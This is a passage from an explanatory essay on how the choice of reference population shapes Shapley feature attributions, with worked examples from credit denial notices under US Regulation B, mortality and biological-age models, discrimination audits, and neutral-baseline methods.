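For the bicycle model, a useful entry might read: "Hour of day: average +3 rentals (95% interval 0 to 5), positive against about 60% of reference hours and negative against about 40%, with a standard deviation of about 130." The percentages are approximate because they come from the cluster averages. When both signs are common, splitting the population into groups the reader already knows is often better. For example, "Income: +32 compared with denied applicants, −23 compared with approved applicants" is much more informative than "income: +0.1".

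## Whom should a rejected applicant be compared with?

A lender that rejects someone has several groups to compare them with, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Compared with | Question the attributions answer |
|---|---|
| All applicants | Why did this person do worse (or better) than a typical applicant? |
| All approved applicants | Why did this person do worse than the people who got a loan? |
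| Barely approved applicants, just above the cutoff | What left this person short of the people who only just passed? |
| The nearest approved applicants | What separates this person from similar people who passed? |
| One ideal applicant | Where did this person lose points? |

Only the comparison with all applicants includes other people the lender rejected. If every reference case was approved, the reference prediction is on the approved side of the cutoff. By efficiency, the attributions then have a negative total, so at least one feature must count against the applicant. This need not be true when the comparison is with all applicants. In the invented credit example, at the branch that approved only 10% of its applicants, all three features counted in the rejected person's favour, so the branch could not use any of them to explain the rejection.

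### A rejected LendingClub borrower

Merrick and Taly tried two of these comparisons on a five-feature model of default risk trained on LendingClub loans. They assumed a cutoff that accepts 15% of applications and picked a high-income borrower with a predicted risk of 0.28, whose rejection looked strange. Positive attributions count against the borrower.

| Reference population | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
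|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts have the largest attribution in both comparisons, and no attribution changes sign. But the gap to explain grows by 0.09, and 0.07 of that increase is attributed to the three features that received no attribution in the first row. The 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.0007, so sampling noise doesn't explain the change. Merrick and Taly argue that someone who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that credit score, income and debts were unimportant for the rejection.

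I think they are right. Because 85% of applications are rejected, the averaging rule makes the first row mostly a comparison with other rejected applicants. That group's average risk is (0.14 − 0.15 × 0.05)/0.85, or about 0.16. Against rejected applicants alone, we estimate that recently opened accounts still get about 0.10, while credit score, income and debt ratio get approximately zero. So the recent accounts set this borrower apart from nearly everyone, while the other three features set them apart mainly from accepted applicants.

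An applicant with the average risk of 0.14 would very probably have been rejected too. Explaining why the borrower's risk was 0.28 rather than 0.14 therefore means explaining why the borrower was unusually risky for a rejected applicant.

A lender that gives only two reasons would name the same two under either comparison, but the third and fourth reasons differ. This example covers only one borrower, and Merrick and Taly didn't try a comparison with barely approved applicants, which would be more natural for someone who narrowly missed approval.

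### What US lenders have to disclose

United States law bears on this choice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives its official interpretation of this requirement in *Comment for 1002.9*.

Lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a denial. The regulation sets no number, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one, even if the applicant may not see its connection with creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile".

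That requirement counts against Conditional Shapley, because a lender that copied the method's top-ranked features into a notice could name a factor the system hadn't scored.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 describes two acceptable methods for picking the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the second uses the average for all applicants. A lender may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it, so the people in the comparison may have applied years earlier. Any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these is also acceptable.

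The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but its list of revised comments doesn't include the comment on choosing reasons, which still contained both methods in late August. According to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, the April rule concerns disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, and took effect on 21 July. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a lawsuit filed on 29 October over three protections that the CFPB removed or narrowed.

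### The two official methods as Shapley attributions

A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. Write it as f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), where gᵢ(xᵢ) is the number of points for factor i. The points for one factor don't depend on the others, so the order in which the factors arrive makes no difference, just as in a linear model. The Marginal Shapley attribution is therefore:

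φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − the average of gᵢ(rᵢ) over the reference population

This is the applicant's points for the factor minus the group's average points for it, the same quantity as in the CFPB's comment. The factor that "fell furthest below" the average is the one with the most negative attribution. So a lender that uses either official method on a scorecard is already ranking factors by their Marginal Shapley attributions. The reference group is barely approved applicants in one method and all applicants in the other.

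The lender has to average the customers' points rather than look up the points for an average customer. The two results can differ because scorecards usually award points in bands.

An invented scorecard shows how much the attributions can depend on the reference. The passing score is 200, and the lender approves 70% of applicants. The rejected applicant scores 180: 70 points for payment history, 40 for card utilisation, 30 for length of credit history and 40 for recent credit applications. The table's second column lists each reference's average points in that order, and the other columns give the attributions.

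| Reference | Average points | Payment history | Utilisation | Length of history | Recent applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 95, 60, 40, 40 | −25 | −20 | −10 | 0 | −55 |
| All approved | 104, 66, 44, 41 | −34 | −26 | −14 | −1 | −75 |
| Barely approved | 76, 44, 48, 34 | −6 | −4 | −18 | +6 | −22 |
| Nearest approved | 70, 58, 32, 42 | 0 | −18 | −2 | −2 | −22 |
| Ideal applicant | 110, 90, 60, 50 | −40 | −50 | −30 | −10 | −130 |

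The two official methods give different main reasons for this rejection. The main reason is payment history if the lender compares this person with all applicants, but length of credit history if it compares them with barely approved applicants, who at this lender tend to have mediocre payment records but long credit histories. A notice listing two reasons would give payment history and utilisation under the first method, or length of credit history and payment history under the second, and either notice would follow the comment.

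The nearest approved applicants have the same payment history points as this person, so payment history gets an attribution of zero, even though this person's points are 25 below the average for all applicants. These results aren't close to those of either official method, so a lender using this comparison would have to rely on the CFPB's more general statement that various methods can comply.

If a rejected applicant is compared with the ideal applicant, the main reason for rejection is the factor on which they fell furthest short of the maximum points. This depends partly on how many points the scorecard offers for each factor. Utilisation is worth up to 90 points here and recent applications only 50, so recent applications could hardly ever be the main reason.

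The official methods and Shapley attributions give the same results only if the model is additive. In a model with interactions, the points for utilisation might depend on payment history, so there is no separate "score for each factor" to compare with an average. Marginal Shapley is one natural way to extend the calculation to such models, but a lender can't cite the additive result as proof of compliance for them.

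The attributions also depend on which model output is explained. Many models add up log-odds and then convert the total to a probability, which isn't additive. With a single baseline, this conversion changes the sizes of the attributions but not their ranking, whereas with a population it can change both. A lender that wants to stay close to the comment should therefore explain the log-odds score rather than the probability.

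### One baseline for every rejected applicant

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposes using Baseline Shapley to explain why applicants were denied credit. Their method compares a rejected applicant with one reference point on the approved side of the cutoff and divides the difference in the log-odds of default among the features. They first derive it for models with two or three interacting features by averaging over the orders in which the features can be changed, then show that the result equals Baseline Shapley.

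Any reference point works mathematically. Nair and colleagues describe a common practice of setting every feature at or near its best value, and suggest that percentiles such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the closest point on the decision boundary, which would show applicants the smallest change that leads to approval. But the boundary is itself an estimate, and a reference that varies by applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Another option is the closest point the applicant can reach by changing only the features under their control.

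In the worked example by Nair and colleagues, the reference is the 75th percentile of each feature. They don't argue for this particular choice. The data are simulated to resemble 50,000 credit card customers with ten features, and the model is a neural network whose predictions can move only in the expected direction when any of six features changes. Nair and colleagues think credit models should generally have this property, since the reasons for a rejection won't be sensible if missed payments can lower the predicted risk. The reference has a default risk of 1.6%, and the lender declines anyone above 25%.

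One declined applicant has a predicted risk of 29.4%. Credit age, the time since the applicant's first credit product, accounts for 59.5% of the gap in log-odds. Credit inquiries (lenders' requests for the applicant's credit history) in the past 12 months account for 31.2%, and credit card inquiries in the past 24 months account for 5.7%.

Most of this gap has little to do with the decision, because the baseline is a very safe customer. On the log-odds scale, the baseline is at −4.12, the cutoff at −1.10 and the applicant at −0.88. The applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22, so about 93% of the 3.24 gap that the attributions explain is the distance between the baseline and the cutoff. Credit age may well be the main reason the applicant looks riskier than the baseline, but it may not be what separated the applicant from the people who just passed.

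A fixed baseline has the practical advantage of comparing everyone with the same standard. In an additive model, two applicants with the same credit age then get the same attribution for it. If the reference were each applicant's nearest approved applicants, the two attributions could differ, and the lender would have to explain why.

The second declined applicant, with a risk of 85.8%, illustrates a different problem. Three measures of overdue debt receive 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the gap, and credit age receives 26.5%. (The shares total more than 100% because a few other features count slightly in the applicant's favour.) A list of the top four reasons would therefore include overdue debt three times. The three measures are also highly correlated, which makes some of the hybrid inputs unrealistic.

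Nair and colleagues deal with both problems by revealing correlated features together, as if they were one feature. Overdue debt then gets 75.7% and credit age 30.2%. Grouping helps with correlated features whatever the reference is, but the lender still has to decide which features belong together.

### The nearest approved applicants

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, by researchers at J.P. Morgan, gives each rejected applicant their own reference population. Its method, Counterfactual SHAP, is meant for people who want to overturn a decision. For example, it would compare a customer with new accounts and no mortgage to approved customers in a similar position, rather than to a population full of homeowners.

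The program converts every feature to a percentile, so that income and account age are on the same scale. The distance between two people is the sum of their percentile differences. The program then finds the 100 nearest training cases that received the opposite decision and uses them as the background data for ordinary Marginal Shapley attributions. SHAP's default sample is also 100 cases.

Each feature also gets a direction sign:

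direction of feature i = the sign of (the average of feature i among the 100 cases − xᵢ)

If the nearby approved applicants have been in their jobs for six years on average and the rejected applicant has been in theirs for four, the sign for time in the job is +1, meaning "increase". In one of the paper's examples, two rejected cases have similar attributions, but one needs a higher value of the leading feature and the other needs a lower one, so only the signs distinguish them.

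The researchers tested the method with simulated applicants. Each applicant looks at the k features that contributed most to the rejection, ignores any that counted in their favour, and moves the rest in the indicated directions until the model approves. In the main test, the applicant splits the effort among the features at random. Effort is the total number of percentiles moved, so raising income from the 40th to the 55th percentile and lowering utilisation from the 70th to the 60th takes an effort of 25. If the model never approves, the effort counts as infinite.

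The experiments used a tree-based model trained on each of three datasets: home equity credit lines (HELOC), LendingClub loans, and wine quality, where a bad rating stands in for a rejection. Each test used 4,000 rejected cases from the test set, or all of them if there were fewer. The competing methods were three versions of ordinary SHAP, which used as background the training set, cases with the opposite actual outcome, or cases with the opposite predicted outcome. The last version, whose background amounts to "all approved applicants", was the strongest of the three.

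The next table compares Counterfactual SHAP with the strongest rival. Each number is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to an easier change, minus the percentage in which it led to a harder one.

| Dataset | 1 feature | 2 features | 3 features | 4 features | 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −1.0 | +3.7 | +6.3 | +5.1 | +6.4 |
| LendingClub | −7.8 | +1.6 | +5.0 | +9.8 | +17.1 |
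| Wine quality | +7.9 | +15.3 | +15.2 | +12.0 | +9.7 |

The paper concludes that Counterfactual SHAP beats its rivals on all three datasets, but this holds only when applicants change two or more features. When they change only the top feature, it loses on both credit datasets, narrowly on HELOC and more clearly on LendingClub. The margins measure how often a method required a smaller change than its rival, not how much smaller the change was. A margin of 17.1 means about 59 wins for every 41 losses if there are no ties.

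Counterfactual SHAP's results depend heavily on the number of neighbours used as the reference. With only the single nearest case, it does much worse on HELOC and LendingClub, with margins as low as −31.7 and −28.0. It does best with between 10 and 100 neighbours, depending on the dataset. In a separate test, the changed applications also ended up closer to real cases than those from the rival methods, so the simulated applicants weren't crossing the cutoff by becoming unrealistic.

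### Does the test favour Counterfactual SHAP?

The cost measure depends heavily on the direction signs, which weren't equally good for all the methods. Counterfactual SHAP's signs are specific to each applicant. Ordinary SHAP has none, so the researchers gave the rival methods a global sign for each feature, the same for every applicant, based on whether the feature rises or falls with the outcome across the training data.

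Suppose a model gives its highest scores to wines with moderate acidity. To raise the score, acidity must go down in a wine that has too much and up in one that has too little, so any global sign is wrong for one of them. A rival method could correctly rank acidity first for both wines and still have the acidity of one changed in the wrong direction. It would then do worse in the comparison because of the sign it was given, even if its attributions were just as good.

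A fair test of the reference population would give every method the same signs, either all global or all specific to the applicant. The paper doesn't include such a test, but the researchers did vary the number of neighbours up to 1,000, which provides some indirect evidence. The wine training set has only 3,428 cases, so the nearest 1,000 must make up a large share of all the wines with the opposite prediction. The attributions should therefore become more like those of the strongest competing method, which uses that whole group, and the margin should shrink towards zero. Instead, it falls to −37.0 when five features can change.

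The signs are the most likely explanation. With 1,000 neighbours, they point towards the average of a broad group, which may be a poor guide for a particular wine. On the credit datasets, the margins for five features shrink but stay positive, at 3.7 and 7.7. This doesn't show how much of the original advantage came from the signs, but it suggests that the signs can change the result by tens of points.

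The choice of distance may also help Counterfactual SHAP. The program picks neighbours by total percentile difference, and the main test uses the same measure for applicants' effort. It is reassuring that the results were similar with another formula for effort and when applicants divided their effort in proportion to the attributions. But both formulas use percentiles, so they treat moving ten percentiles in income as no harder than moving ten in recent credit inquiries, and few borrowers would agree with that.

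The direction signs are part of the proposal, so it's fair to credit the better results to the proposal as a whole. The experiment gives some support for using nearby approved applicants with the direction signs when people can change several things. It is much weaker evidence that this reference population produces better attributions, and it doesn't test what real applicants do with the attributions.

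### Reasons and advice

A reason for denial describes a decision the lender has already made, while advice is about a future application. US rules require lenders to give the reason. Under the CFPB's comments, they don't have to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice can therefore meet this requirement without showing which direction of change would help the applicant.

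The applicant with a 29.4% risk in Nair and colleagues' example shows how much the main reason for a rejection can differ from useful advice. The main reason is credit age, which nobody can increase except by waiting. But the applicant missed the cutoff by only 0.22 in log-odds, and three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01. Nair and colleagues' plots show a roughly linear effect for inquiries, so one fewer would have lowered the log-odds by about 0.34, which would probably have been enough for approval. Good advice might be to avoid new credit applications and try again once one of the three inquiries is more than a year old.

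Inquiries still shouldn't replace credit age as the main reason just because they are easier to change. Credit age accounts for nearly twice as much of the gap in the baseline comparison as inquiries do, and an applicant is entitled to know about a factor that mattered even if they can't change it.

A comparison with the nearest approved applicants doesn't automatically give good advice either. On the invented scorecard, it correctly directs the rejected applicant to card utilisation, where those applicants have 18 more points. But gaining 18 points would bring the applicant to 198, still 2 short of approval. The lender can find this out only by changing the application and running the model again, which is a search for a counterfactual. The lender also has to check whether the applicant can make the change and whether it would affect other features. For example, opening a new card to lower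 utilisation would add a recent application.

Useful advice can also involve a factor that was not a reason for the rejection. The scorecard applicant has an average number of points for recent applications, so that factor's attribution is zero when the reference population is all applicants. But the applicant could gain 10 more points on it, which would be enough to pass when combined with 10 more from utilisation.

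A lender can give both reasons and advice, as long as it puts them on separate lines. For this applicant, the reasons might read: "Compared with applicants who only just passed, you lost the most points on length of credit history, followed by payment history." The advice might read: "You would have been approved with 20 more points for card utilisation and your other details unchanged."

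## How is a reference chosen when no comparison is given?

A rejected loan applicant can compare the decision with getting the loan, but a patient who learns that a model puts their risk of dying within 15 years at 40% has no obvious comparison. They might wonder why their risk differs from the average person's, a healthy person's, or their own ten years ago. Someone still has to choose a reference population. Researchers have proposed using people who share the patient's fixed traits, using cases whose predictions are in some sense neutral, or choosing the population based on what the patient wants to do with the answer.

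### People with the same fixed traits

Chen and colleagues tried matching with a neural network they had trained on a US health survey to predict 15-year mortality. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. When the reference was a random draw from the whole survey, age and sex had large attributions because the draw included many women and younger people. Epidemiologists are unlikely to compare a 74-year-old man with the general population, so Chen and colleagues switched the reference to older men. The attribution for sex disappeared, the one for age shrank, and physical activity became much more important.

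They suggest that activity matters more here because it does more for active life expectancy in older people. The hybrid inputs make this plausible. When the reference is the whole survey, the calculation adds activity before age in half of the orders, and then measures its effect at other people's ages. It measures the effect only at older ages when the reference is older men. It's also possible that this man's activity level is more unusual among older men than among people in general.

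The disappearance of sex tells us nothing about men's mortality, because it follows from the formula. Suppose every reference case r has the same value of feature i as the explained input, so rᵢ = xᵢ. Take any subset S of the other features. The hybrids h(r, S ∪ {i}) and h(r, S) can differ only in feature i, which is xᵢ in one and rᵢ in the other. Those values are equal, so the two hybrids are the same input and the model gives them the same output:

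f(h(r, S ∪ {i})) − f(h(r, S)) = 0 for every S and every r

Every term in the Shapley sum is therefore zero, so feature i's Baseline Shapley attribution against r is zero. The Marginal Shapley attribution is an average of these Baseline Shapley attributions, so it is also zero.

The proof holds for any model, so sex would get zero even if the model depended on sex alone. Conditional Shapley gives the same result, because a filter that everyone passes leaves the average unchanged.

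If the reference group only roughly matches the person on a feature, that feature's attribution shrinks but doesn't disappear. The older men in this study were between 62 and 75, so a man of 74 is older than most of them. If predicted risk rose by 2 points for each year of age, his attribution for age would be +48 against a population with an average age of 50, and +10 against a group with an average age of 69.

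Chen and colleagues chose the reference group automatically by using k-means to sort the training cases into eight clusters by age and sex. Each person's reference was everyone in the cluster whose centre was nearest. They recommend clustering on meaningful features that people can't change. People can't lower their risk by getting younger, and mixing the values of similar people should produce fewer unrealistic combinations.

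With fixed clusters, though, the attribution for age can change sign when a man moves from one cluster to the next, even if his predicted risk hardly changes. If one cluster of men ends at 61, a man of that age is among the oldest in it, so when risk rises with age, his age gets a positive attribution. A year later he is among the youngest in the next cluster, and his age gets a negative one.

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation test similar to the earlier one on loan defaults. They replaced older men's features one at a time, in order of attribution, with the average for older men. Attributions that used older men as the reference did substantially better than those that used the general population, both for features that raised the predicted risk and for those that lowered it.

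As with the loans, that result was close to guaranteed, because the test and the matched attributions both compare each man with other older men. It confirms that the matched attributions reflect a comparison with older men, which is what Chen and colleagues wanted to check, but it doesn't show whether that is the right comparison for a patient.

### Healthy people of the same age

A reference window centered on each person avoids the problem with cluster edges. Meyer, Mejia and colleagues (2025), in *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine*, built a model that estimates age from six blood measurements and sex. They trained it on healthy patients at a hospital in Bangkok, so a prediction well above someone's real age may be a sign of poor health. To explain a person's prediction, they use a reference population of healthy people in the training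 data who are within about two years of that person's age.

Matching the reference population on age takes out the part of each measurement that is normal for the person's age. It doesn't set any attribution to zero, because age isn't an input to this model. Suppose blood sugar tends to be higher in healthy 70-year-olds than in healthy 40-year-olds. A healthy 70-year-old with blood sugar typical of that age would get a positive attribution for it if the reference included all ages, but one close to zero if the reference included only other healthy 70-year-olds.

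The model also tends to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people, so Meyer and colleagues subtract its typical error at each age. They shift the reference prediction by the same amount, which leaves the attributions unchanged. The attributions add up to roughly the number of years by which the person seems older or younger than they are.

For patients with chronic kidney disease, creatinine contributed most to the extra years. This is reassuring because creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys filter from the blood, and the training data included no kidney patients. But creatinine might also have contributed most if the reference had included people of all ages, so the result doesn't show that matching by age was necessary. Sex can still receive an attribution, because it is an input and the reference includes both men and women.

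Slightly before this study, *Explainable machine learning framework to predict personalized physiological aging* (Bernard, Doumard and colleagues, 2023) explained a similar model by comparing people with others of the same age, healthy or not. Including unhealthy people can change which values stand out. If most 75-year-olds had raised blood sugar, a 75-year-old with raised blood sugar would look ordinary among all people of that age but unwell among the healthy ones. A doctor screening for diabetes would presumably want to compare patients with the healthy group.

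Sundararajan and Najmi suggest matching for loans too, with a single baseline. They think a rejected applicant will usually find it more useful to hear about things they can change, such as lacking a high-school diploma, than about their age. A baseline with the applicant's own age gives age an attribution of zero. They acknowledge that selecting the baseline and interpreting the result then takes extra work.

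A baseline that keeps some of the applicant's own values works better for giving advice than for explaining a rejection. In the Wells Fargo example, credit age was the main reason for one applicant's high risk. A baseline with the applicant's own credit age would have removed credit age from the list of reasons.

### What matching hides from an audit

Matching causes trouble when the matched trait is the one under investigation. The moving company's men-only model gives a score of 0 to a woman who isn't a good lifter. Her attributions depend on whom the auditor compares her with:

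| Reference population | Reference prediction | Sex | Lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Men | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Women | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model uses only sex and rejects all women, an auditor who matches the reference population on sex will compare a rejected woman only with other women. Every attribution will then be zero, because the model rejects them too.

Matching on a trait can also shift its effect to another feature. Suppose the company scores lifting out of 100, and hires men who score at least 40 and women who score at least 80. It turns down a woman who scored 60. Compared with a woman who scored 85 and was hired, lifting gets −1 and sex gets 0. Compared with a man who also scored 60, sex gets −1 and lifting gets 0. The matched explanation is true, since a score of 85 would have got her the job, but it hides the fact that the company requires a higher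 score from women.

A Marginal Shapley attribution of zero for sex or race can therefore mean that the model does not use the trait, or that everyone in the reference population has the same value for it as the person being explained. (Positive and negative comparisons can also cancel.) An auditor can usually tell which by checking that column of the background table. A non-zero attribution means that the model uses the trait, because Marginal Shapley, unlike Conditional Shapley, always gives zero to a feature that the model does not use.

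In a discrimination audit, it makes more sense to match on the legitimate factors and let the protected trait vary, as in the comparison with the man who scored 60. Whoever picks the reference can understate a feature's role. *RelShap* cites earlier evidence that manipulated or heavily skewed background data can substantially distort SHAP explanations.

### A baseline on the decision boundary

Many decisions depend on which side of a cutoff the prediction falls. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network), Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) call this cutoff the neutrality value and argue that the model's prediction for the baseline should equal it. The attributions then add up to the difference between the prediction and the cutoff.

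The standard reference is a baseline of zeros, but the model's prediction for that baseline may have nothing to do with the decision. Izzo and colleagues also object that, with this baseline, a yes-or-no feature always gets an attribution of zero when its value is 0, which follows from the proof above. If a model codes "has missed a payment" as 1, a borrower's record of never missing one gets an attribution of zero.

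Many inputs usually have a prediction exactly at the cutoff, so Izzo and colleagues need a rule for picking one. They choose a percentile p and give every feature that raises the output its value at that percentile. Features that lower the output get their value at percentile 100 − p, so that all the features are equally favourable. As p goes from 0 to 100, every feature moves from its least favourable value to its most favourable, so if the output changes continuously, it must equal the cutoff at some p.

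The invented credit score from earlier was income − utilisation + 5 × account age, with a cutoff of 50. Suppose the rule reaches 50 at the 65th percentile, where income is 62 and account age is 7 years. Utilisation is then at its 35th percentile, 47, and the baseline scores 62 − 47 + 35 = 50. The rejected applicant, with an income of 60, a utilisation of 50 and a four-year-old account, gets −2 for income, −3 for utilisation and −15 for account age. These add up to −20, the amount by which the applicant missed the cutoff.

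This simple search works for a single-layer network. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues repeat it backwards through the layers. This produces several baselines, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of layers.

The method was tested on 100 synthetic datasets and on data about credit card defaults, against baselines that included zeros, the average input and the data distribution. As features were removed, only the neutral baseline made the model's confidence fall steadily to zero on both kinds of data. With that baseline, confidence had to end at zero, because the model's prediction for it is 0.5 and the log-odds of 0.5 are zero.

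In another test, Izzo and colleagues replaced the most important features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it performed. The data distribution did best on the synthetic data and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data. They conclude that the two rank features about equally well. The main reason to prefer the neutral baseline is therefore what its attributions add up to.

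### Real cases with an average prediction

A baseline built from percentiles may not resemble anybody. In a July 2026 working paper, Hentschel proposes using real cases instead. He mainly wants to explain why a prediction differs from the model's average prediction, so he looks for training cases whose predictions are close to that average. The program starts with, for example, the 100 nearest cases, then slides this window up or down until the group's mean prediction is as close to the average as possible. The same data and model always produce the same group, which removes the variation caused by random sampling. Everyone also gets the same reference population, whereas Counterfactual SHAP finds new neighbours for each applicant.

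This partly answers the objection from Kumar and colleagues that no case may have a prediction near the average, because the method finds such cases when they exist. It can't help the bank whose applicants all have a risk of 2% or 22%, since none of them is near the 12% average. For sparse data, Hentschel advises widening the window and reporting how far the group's mean prediction is from the target, but for this bank a wider window would only restore the original mixture of 2% and 22% applicants.

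He illustrates the method with the regression model f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input, (0, 0), is 1. The table gives the mean attributions over a million explained cases.

| Reference | Reference prediction | Mean attribution of x₁ | Mean attribution of x₂ |
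|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One neutral point | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| 100 random cases | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 100 simulated neutral cases | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.53 |
| 101 observed neutral cases | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The attributions in the neutral rows should add up to about 0, but they add up to 0.06. The explained cases must have had an average prediction of 2.06, which is further from 2 than the average of a million random draws should be. The same excess affects every row, so the comparison between references still holds.

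The first feature gets 1.68 against one neutral point but only 0.62 against the neutral population. From the table, the point's x₂ must be about 1.62. Izzo and colleagues would put both features at the same percentile, which makes x₁ 1.62 as well and the prediction 0.62² + 1.62 ≈ 2. Only about one case in twenty has a value that high on each feature, so Hentschel is right that the point is unrepresentative.

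The comparison is a little unfair to Izzo and colleagues, whose rule assumes that the output only rises or only falls as each feature increases. This model's output falls and then rises as x₁ increases, so the point (−0.62, −0.62) also has equal percentiles and a prediction of 2, and it is much closer to the bulk of the data. Against that point, the mean attributions would be about −0.55 and +0.61, which reverses both signs. This disagreement between two neutral points is an even stronger argument against relying on a single one.

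### Is the neutral population canonical?

Hentschel calls his reference population canonical, which suggests that it is the natural choice for anyone asking about the average prediction. But the whole population has the same average prediction, and it gives different attributions. Consider the input (0, 0), with a prediction of 1:

| Reference population | Reference prediction | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
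|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Observed neutral cases | 2 | −0.44 | −0.56 |

Both rows explain why the prediction is 1 rather than 2. x₂ gets zero when the reference is everyone, because this case has exactly the average value of x₂. It gets more than half of the shortfall when the reference is the neutral cases, because cases with a prediction of 2 tend to have a high x₂.

Hentschel acknowledges that populations with equal mean predictions can give different attributions, and says these two correspond to different questions. Hwang and colleagues similarly treat the background distribution as part of what is being estimated, so the rows estimate different quantities. Hentschel prefers the neutral cases because each has roughly the reference prediction, whereas the whole population reaches it by averaging high and low ones. That seems a good reason if we want to compare a case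 with typical outcomes, but a less convincing one if we want to know what is unusual about the case, since no value of x₂ is more ordinary than 0.

The neutral level also depends on the output's scale. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a risk of 2% and half have a risk of 50%. The average probability is 26%, but the average log-odds correspond to a risk of about 12.5%, so the analyst would look for neutral applicants at different risk levels depending on which output they were explaining. The "canonical" choice is therefore a sensible convention, and an analyst who adopts it still has to state the scale and the width of the window.

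Hentschel's appendix applies the same idea to decisions, using real cases near the cutoff. For a lender, this resembles the comparison with barely approved applicants, but it also includes those who were narrowly rejected. With more than two outcomes, there is no single boundary. Explaining why a model read a digit as a 5 rather than a 9 requires images that it scores about equally as 5s and 9s, while explaining why it read a 5 rather than a 4 requires a different set.

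The filler for a single feature can also be chosen to be neutral. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, explains why a language model classifies the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. When the filler word "brief" replaces "confusing", the model gives the review a 3% probability of being negative. When "practice" also replaces "plot", the probability rises to 51%. The word "plot" then seems to make the review much less negative, but only because "practice" raised the probability. Lu argues that a filler word should give the model as little information as possible about the label.

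### Letting the user's aims decide

Watson argues that whether an explanation is good depends on who wants it and what they plan to do with it. His "rational Shapley values" use those plans to select the reference. The user lists possible actions and hypotheses, says how good each action would be if each hypothesis were true, and gives each hypothesis a starting probability. The user also proposes several candidate populations, specifying the outcome their members should have, which features are held fixed, and how the others may vary.

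The program first computes ordinary attributions against the whole dataset. It updates the probabilities in light of them and finds the expected value of the best action:

reward = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ_h p(h | attributions) × u(a, h)

Here p is the updated probability of hypothesis h, and u is the value of action a if h is true. The program then does the same for each candidate population whose description fits at least one case, and keeps the population with the highest reward. Few people could supply all these numbers, so Watson also lets users rank the explanations informally.

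One of Watson's examples is Ruth, a loan applicant whose predicted chance of success is 0.73, just below the cutoff of 0.74 but above the average of 0.70. Comparing her with all applicants would explain why she did slightly better than average, which doesn't help someone whose application failed. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic traits. Gender and marital status get exactly zero, as the proof requires. The length of the loan gets −0.115 in log-odds, which is useful to Ruth because she would rather change the loan than save more. Age gets −0.168, the largest attribution, so the group can't have matched her age exactly.

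Watson also audited his model that imitates COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. He explained the scores of 264 high-risk defendants, 94% of whom were Black, compared with 60% in the full data. As the reference population, he used 356 people aged 33 or younger who had at least one prior offence but a predicted risk in the lower half. He did not match them to the defendants on race, so this audit avoided the problem with matching on a protected trait.

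Under the marginal rule, the gap between Black and white defendants' attributions for race was significantly wider than when the full dataset was the reference. In an additive model, changing the reference would not change this gap, because it would shift both groups' attributions equally. The wider gap suggests that the effect of race on the model's output depends on other features, such as age or prior offences.

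Watson then imagines a 21-year-old Black defendant deciding whether to sue. Suing is worth 5 if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing is worth 0. With probability p of bias, the expected value of suing is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1. The defendant starts at p = 0.5, where suing already has an expected value of 2. Suing is the better choice under both explanations, but Watson prefers the one that uses the selected reference because it makes bias look more likely and so gives a higher expected reward.

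This seems to me a serious problem with the procedure. Suppose one reference raises the probability of bias to 0.7 and another lowers it to 0.3. The rewards are 3.2 and 0.8, so the program keeps the explanation that suggests bias and drops the other. A company that hoped its tool was unbiased could run the same program and keep the explanation that suggests no bias. Evidence is normally valuable because it might change someone's mind, but here the program selects evidence by the conclusion it supports.

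Watson anticipates the charge of confirmation bias. He replies that there may be no cases that fit what the user wants, that a small group will give unstable results, which a proper statistical test should catch, and that users should state their choices openly because others may disagree with them. The first two replies don't help when a convenient group is large, and a group of 356 people is fairly large. Openness helps more, as long as users report every population they tried.

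Another of Watson's examples has two patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical data and a high predicted progression of diabetes. Bert can't imagine giving up bread and pasta, and Ernie loves meat. The procedure gives them different reference populations:

| Patient | Preferred diet | Body mass index | Blood pressure | Total of all ten features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bert | Low-fat | 94.9 | 29.2 | 146 |
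| Ernie | Low-carbohydrate | 42.6 | 66.9 | 129 |

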